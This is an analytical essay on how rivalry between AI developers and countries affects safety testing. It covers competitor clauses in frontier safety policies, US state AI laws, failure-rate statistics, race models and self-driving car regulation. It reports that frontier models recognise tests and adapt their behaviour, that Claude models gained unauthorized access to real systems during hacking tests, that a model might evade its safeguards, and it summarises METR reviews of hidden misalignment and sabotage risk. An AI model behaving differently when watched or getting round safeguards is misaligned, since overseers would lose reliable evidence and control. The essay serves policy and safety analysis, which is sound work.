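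OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) specifies which safeguards a model needs before release, depending on its dangerous capabilities. It lets OpenAI reduce them if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these terms may change.

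Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) allowed looser limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By 2024 the exception had widened to apply whenever another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a more powerful model if it didn't have adequate safeguards ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead.

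Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. The evaluation group METR has since reviewed one of these reports. According to TIME, Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This condition is unusual because it makes the company's caution depend on its position in the race as well as on the danger.

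The idea behind these clauses is sensible, because a company's safeguards prevent less harm once a competitor releases an equally capable model without them. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 attacks a year with an unprotected model. If only one company has a model that capable, its safeguards could prevent nearly all of them. If a competitor then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, most of the criminals will use that one, and the first company's safeguards might prevent only five attacks a year while still blocking as many honest users as before.

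This reasoning works for misuse, where attackers can choose between products, but not for accidents. If a model might act dangerously on its own, a second unsafe model adds another chance of disaster. The clauses can also set off a chain in which one company relaxes its safeguards because of a careless competitor, and a third company cites both to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow this decline but not stop it, since a company can remain slightly better than a competitor that keeps getting worse.

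Comparisons with competitors are also becoming part of the tests. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass partly by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, including weaker AI models. That is reasonable, and it would have helped officials judge Amazon's report. But the same bypass will look less serious as unprotected models improve, so a careless developer in China or California could lower the score for everyone.

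### Rivalry between companies and between countries

A company and its country can lose very different amounts from the same delay. If Anthropic alone spends three months on extra tests, it may lose customers to OpenAI and Google, but the United States keeps most of its lead because those companies are American too. If a law makes all three wait three months, none loses ground to the others, but all may lose ground to Chinese developers.

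A domestic law can therefore solve the problem the competitor clauses describe, at least among American companies. A developer that says it can't be careful alone gives a good reason for a common rule. It can't also cite China to oppose that rule without showing that Chinese developers, rather than American ones, are the competitors that matter. Anthropic accepts this in *Redeploying Fable 5*, where it asks for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

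The pauses in autumn 2026 are evidence that companies don't always need a common rule to pause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. It also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The June order does not cover use by staff.

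Anthropic paused some of its work on frontier models without an incident prompting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

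Delaying training could set a company back more than testing a finished model does, because the next model starts later as well. But the setback may be small. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The pauses show that a frontier company will give up some time for safety while its competitors keep working, but they are weaker evidence that it would give up its place among the leaders.

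### What the state laws demand

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against burdensome state AI laws, citing national and economic security. California already had a frontier AI law, SB 53, which Governor Newsom had signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that December, and Illinois, the only other state with such a law, followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The competitiveness argument therefore didn't stop states from adopting stricter requirements, but these were weaker than SB 1047's would have been.

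| Rule | Evidence it demands | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Repeatable tests before release or most internal use | Yearly audit from 2026 |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | None; developers may offer early access | Federal testers, if the developer takes part |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | A published safety framework, a summary of risk assessments with each new model, and incident reports within 15 days | No required audit |
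| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | No required audit |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | Broadly similar to California's | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The main duties in California and New York apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which addresses the complaint that SB 1047 would burden startups. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is little for companies that spend billions on training, so the public embarrassment of a violation may matter more to them.

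An incident report provides evidence only after something has gone wrong. The framework and the summary come earlier, but they depend on tests the developer has chosen. Illinois adds an independent check, which the other two states lack. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law is the first state law to require yearly audits of large frontier developers. The audits will begin two years later than those in SB 1047 would have.

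Neither California nor New York kept a general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. New York's legislature had passed one in June 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the law closer to California's. It had been easy to argue, in a letter about SB 1047, that such a ban would help China. A duty to publish safety policies is much harder to attack in that way, because publishing takes little time and most leading developers were already doing it.

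California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that promises not to release a model without certain safeguards can be fined if it breaks that promise. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the framework contains a competitor clause, the developer can weaken its safeguards in response to another company's release and still comply with the law.

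## Evidence for systems that act on their own

California can fine AI developers for violating their own safety frameworks, but it does not specify how much testing would show that a system is safe to leave unsupervised. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps, such as running code or sending messages, without asking a person to approve each one. An agent can do harm before anyone checks its work, while a chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only if someone acts on it.

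More capable agents can do more damage, and a bigger possible loss can justify more testing, just as a loss of 600 units made a second test of the scan software worthwhile. These agents are also more useful, both to their owners and in competition with another country, so each month of testing seems to forgo more benefit. The temptation to skip tests is therefore greatest for the most capable agents, which also need the most testing.

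### Three million clean trials

Suppose an agent fails dangerously in a fraction p of its tasks. The chance that it completes n independent tasks without a dangerous failure is (1 − p)^n. For small p, that chance drops to 5% when p × n is about 3. So after n tasks without a dangerous failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The earlier examples of the benefits office and the civilian truck use this rule of thumb.

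To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total. Such a strict limit is reasonable for an agent that handles ten million tasks a day, because it would still fail about ten times a day at that rate.

Trials also require more work as agents take on longer jobs. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Even at ten minutes each, checking three million such jobs would take a person 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Developers can use another AI as the checker, but then they need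 evidence that it is reliable.

Updating a model resets the count of failure-free trials, at least in part. Results from the old version are still informative if the change is small, but testers often can't tell in advance whether it is. An army that replaced its model every 30 days, the pace of the Pentagon's fielding target, and started the count over each time would need 100,000 failure-free trials a day to meet the one-in-a-million standard.

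The 3/n rule also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Frontier models can often recognize tests and sometimes adapt their behavior, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and behaves well whenever it does. Then only 300,000 of the three million clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and they support a limit of one in 100,000. Testers can't make that correction without knowing how often the model recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

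Mistaking a real system for a simulated one can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

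Failures can take a lot of work to find even after they have happened. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no other case as serious.

### What METR could and couldn't confirm

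Developers usually combine several kinds of evidence into an argument that catastrophe is unlikely, rather than trying to prove safety by counting trials. In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argued that severe, hidden misalignment across a model's behavior was very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic claimed only that its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

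METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

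METR did a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR kept its conclusions.

METR had relied on similar reasons before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR relied on the models' limited capabilities when it agreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it was confident partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk of models automating research and development was very low. METR later updated that review and accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack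 of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

Waiting for public use to show that a model is harmless is sensible when the model is weak, but less so as models improve, because the first serious failure could be a catastrophe. It also becomes harder to check that a model is too weak to do great harm. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic.

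By November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but it still considered the catastrophic risk low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A much stronger model might be safe, but the evidence that reassured METR about the July models couldn't show that it is. The developer would need better evidence that the model is aligned or that safeguards would contain it if it isn't.

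Rivalry makes that evidence harder for outsiders to see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave governments and buyers relying on METR's judgment instead of examining the evidence themselves.

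### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry could affect safety when the first team to build a very powerful AI gets a great advantage. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

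A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, it receives s × (1 − e) on average. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then about what it would receive. It has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of

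s = Δ / e

or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

If two countries have an enmity of 0.5 and one leads by 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the second country would receive a payoff of 0.3 by staying behind but nearly 0.4 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4 and winning. The leader could choose complete safety if its lead were 0.5. If the lead stayed at 0.2 but enmity rose to 1, its safety level would fall to 0.2.

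These units are easier to understand as time. If complete safety took 14 months longer than taking no precautions, a seven-month lead, roughly the recent American average, would count as 0.5. If it took 28 months longer, the same lead would count as 0.25. Precautions that take longer therefore have the same effect as a smaller lead, which is a problem if evidence about capable agents keeps taking longer to gather.

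Before anyone knows how large the lead will be, the chance of disaster in the model depends on all the possible leads. If capability ranges from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities face a 42% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts that 42% to 23%, while having five teams instead of two raises it to 67%. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, the chance is zero. Publishing how far ahead a country is could therefore increase the danger, although this result concerns information about capability, not about whether a system is safe.

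The model by Armstrong and colleagues assumes that there is one race with one winner, that everyone knows the exact risk, and that precautions never speed anyone up by preventing setbacks. In 2020 The Anh Han and colleagues modeled a race with many rounds, in which careless teams move faster but may suffer setbacks or penalties. When the finish was near, teams that ignored safety tended to win, and society was worse off. When it was far off, setbacks mattered more, and in some conditions society would have gained from more risk-taking. Robert Trager and colleagues have pointed out that developers may push performance harder when safety becomes easier to achieve. The danger that Armstrong and colleagues identified remains in both cases, but it depends on how long the race lasts and what developers do with the time they save.

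### Can a leader afford more testing?

Some people instead argue that leading a race can improve safety. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could later "cash in" part of it to get safety right. The model partly supports him, because a bigger lead allows more precautions. Amodei makes a similar argument about companies in a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He thinks a company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier.

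*Triple Risk* replies that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would treat safety as an important goal and that China wouldn't attack before the lead became decisive. Even a lead of several months is long enough for many useful tests, so the most serious problem is whether the leading country will ever use that time for testing. If it cuts testing to stay ahead, it can give the same reason next year, and a lead it never uses for testing doesn't make it safer.

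A leading company could make the argument more credible by saying in advance when it will slow down. For example, it could promise to hold back each new model for three months as long as its nearest rival is at least six months behind. Amodei argues that Anthropic had to drop its unilateral commitments to slow or stop in order to stay flexible. Flexibility lets the company respond to surprises, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know whether the company will use its lead for safety.

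### Self-driving cars

American companies have made the race argument to Congress about self-driving cars, which are already in daily use. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Mauricio Peña of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a global race with Chinese companies. Lars Moravy of Tesla warned that China would shape the technology and its standards if the United States didn't lead.

Federal law requires little evidence about how well self-driving cars drive. A company can put self-driving software into a car with ordinary controls without first showing a federal regulator that it drives well, though some states require permits. A car without a steering wheel or pedals needs an exemption from federal vehicle standards, and each manufacturer can get exemptions for at most 2,500 cars a year.

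As introduced, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill from Representative Bob Latta, would raise that limit to 90,000 but also require developers to prepare a safety case, a kind of evidence that federal law doesn't currently demand. How much this requirement helps depends on whether regulators can reject a weak safety case before the cars go on sale. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a stricter bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, which would make companies define the conditions in which their cars can drive safely and keep the cars within them.

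The 3/n rule can be used to estimate how much driving might be needed as evidence of safety. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was lower than a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, 2,500 cars would need a little over two years to cover that distance, while 90,000 would need about three weeks. But if the software were twice as deadly as human drivers, the smaller fleet would be involved in about three deaths in a year and the larger one in about 98. Regulators could get much of the larger fleet's speed and the smaller fleet's lower risk by raising the limit on fleet size in steps as the cars accumulate miles safely.

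Less severe crashes provide evidence sooner because they are more common. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. That is good evidence about ordinary driving in the cities where Waymo operates, but it didn't rule out failures in less common situations. That December, Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses.

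The argument that competition with China justifies less testing is weak for self-driving cars. American rules bar Chinese self-driving software from new cars starting with the 2027 model year, so a Chinese company can't take Waymo's American passengers while Waymo runs a test. American companies might lose customers abroad, but China has also tightened its rules. In April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, China's industry ministry restricted carmakers' advertising and remote updates of driver-assistance software.

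A better argument for deploying self-driving cars quickly is that about 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Kalra and David Groves calculated in 2017 that introducing the cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. This argument doesn't depend on competition with China. It supports a modest safety threshold, but someone still has to show that the cars meet it.

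### Ways to keep a bar under rivalry

A government that takes rivalry seriously can try to get the same evidence in less time. Software tests can run in parallel, and testers can concentrate on situations that make failure more likely. If a failure is 1,000 times as common in those situations as in normal use, 3,000 trials without a failure provide as much evidence as three million ordinary ones. This works only for failures the testers have thought of, and only if they are right about the factor of 1,000.

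Staged release helps with failures nobody anticipated. Suppose an agent would handle a million tasks a day at full scale, and its developer starts with 1% of them. If the agent fails once in 100,000 tasks, the developer should see a failure after about ten days, whereas a full release would produce ten a day. But at the 1% stage, completing three million tasks without a failure would take 300 days. Staged release can therefore reveal common failures with little harm, but it takes a long time to find rare ones. Like any pilot, it doesn't help if one early failure could be catastrophic.

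A safety case can reduce the number of trials needed by combining safeguards. If an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each fails once in 100 times, all three fail together only once in a million times. Testers could check each safeguard's rate with about 300 trials without a failure. But if the other two safeguards each fail half the time when the first one fails, all three fail together once in 400 times. A model that tried to evade its safeguards could cause this kind of joint failure, so the developer also needs evidence about how the safeguards fail together.

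When a government decides it can't wait for the missing evidence, it can grant a waiver that expires after a fixed time or amount of use unless the developer supplies that evidence. The burden of proof then returns to the party that wants to keep the system running, which gives the developer a reason to finish the study. Exemptions for unusual cars work partly this way, because they are temporary and limited in number. An expiring waiver is less useful if the agency renews it automatically, or if so many people come to depend on the system that nobody dares to switch it off. Companies could also put an end date on the clauses that let them weaken safeguards because of a competitor.

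These measures make evidence easier to get or limit the harm from going without it. They don't remove the reason to race, but an agreement could. In the two-country example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, racing gives the leader a payoff of 0.4 and the second country 0.2. If both chose complete safety, the leader would still win and receive 1, and the second country would receive 0.5. But if the leader kept its promise, the second country could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and receive nearly 0.8. If both countries went back to racing whenever cheating was caught in time, the agreement would hold only if the chance of catching it in time were at least 50%.

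Verification is therefore essential, and *Triple Risk* identifies the main difficulty as getting countries to accept the necessary monitoring. Better algorithms may also eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware, which is much harder to monitor than large data centers.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has close social ties to AI companies, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last objection is the most serious, because an evaluator that a company can dismiss may discover a broken promise but can't make the company keep it. Public reporting would still help, since competitors could stop relying on a promise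 once they knew that someone had broken it.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk precise enough for an auditor to verify. It is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. The first reciprocal commitments should therefore cover things an inspector can observe, such as whether a training run stopped, whether a model had internet access, and whether a promised test took place before release.
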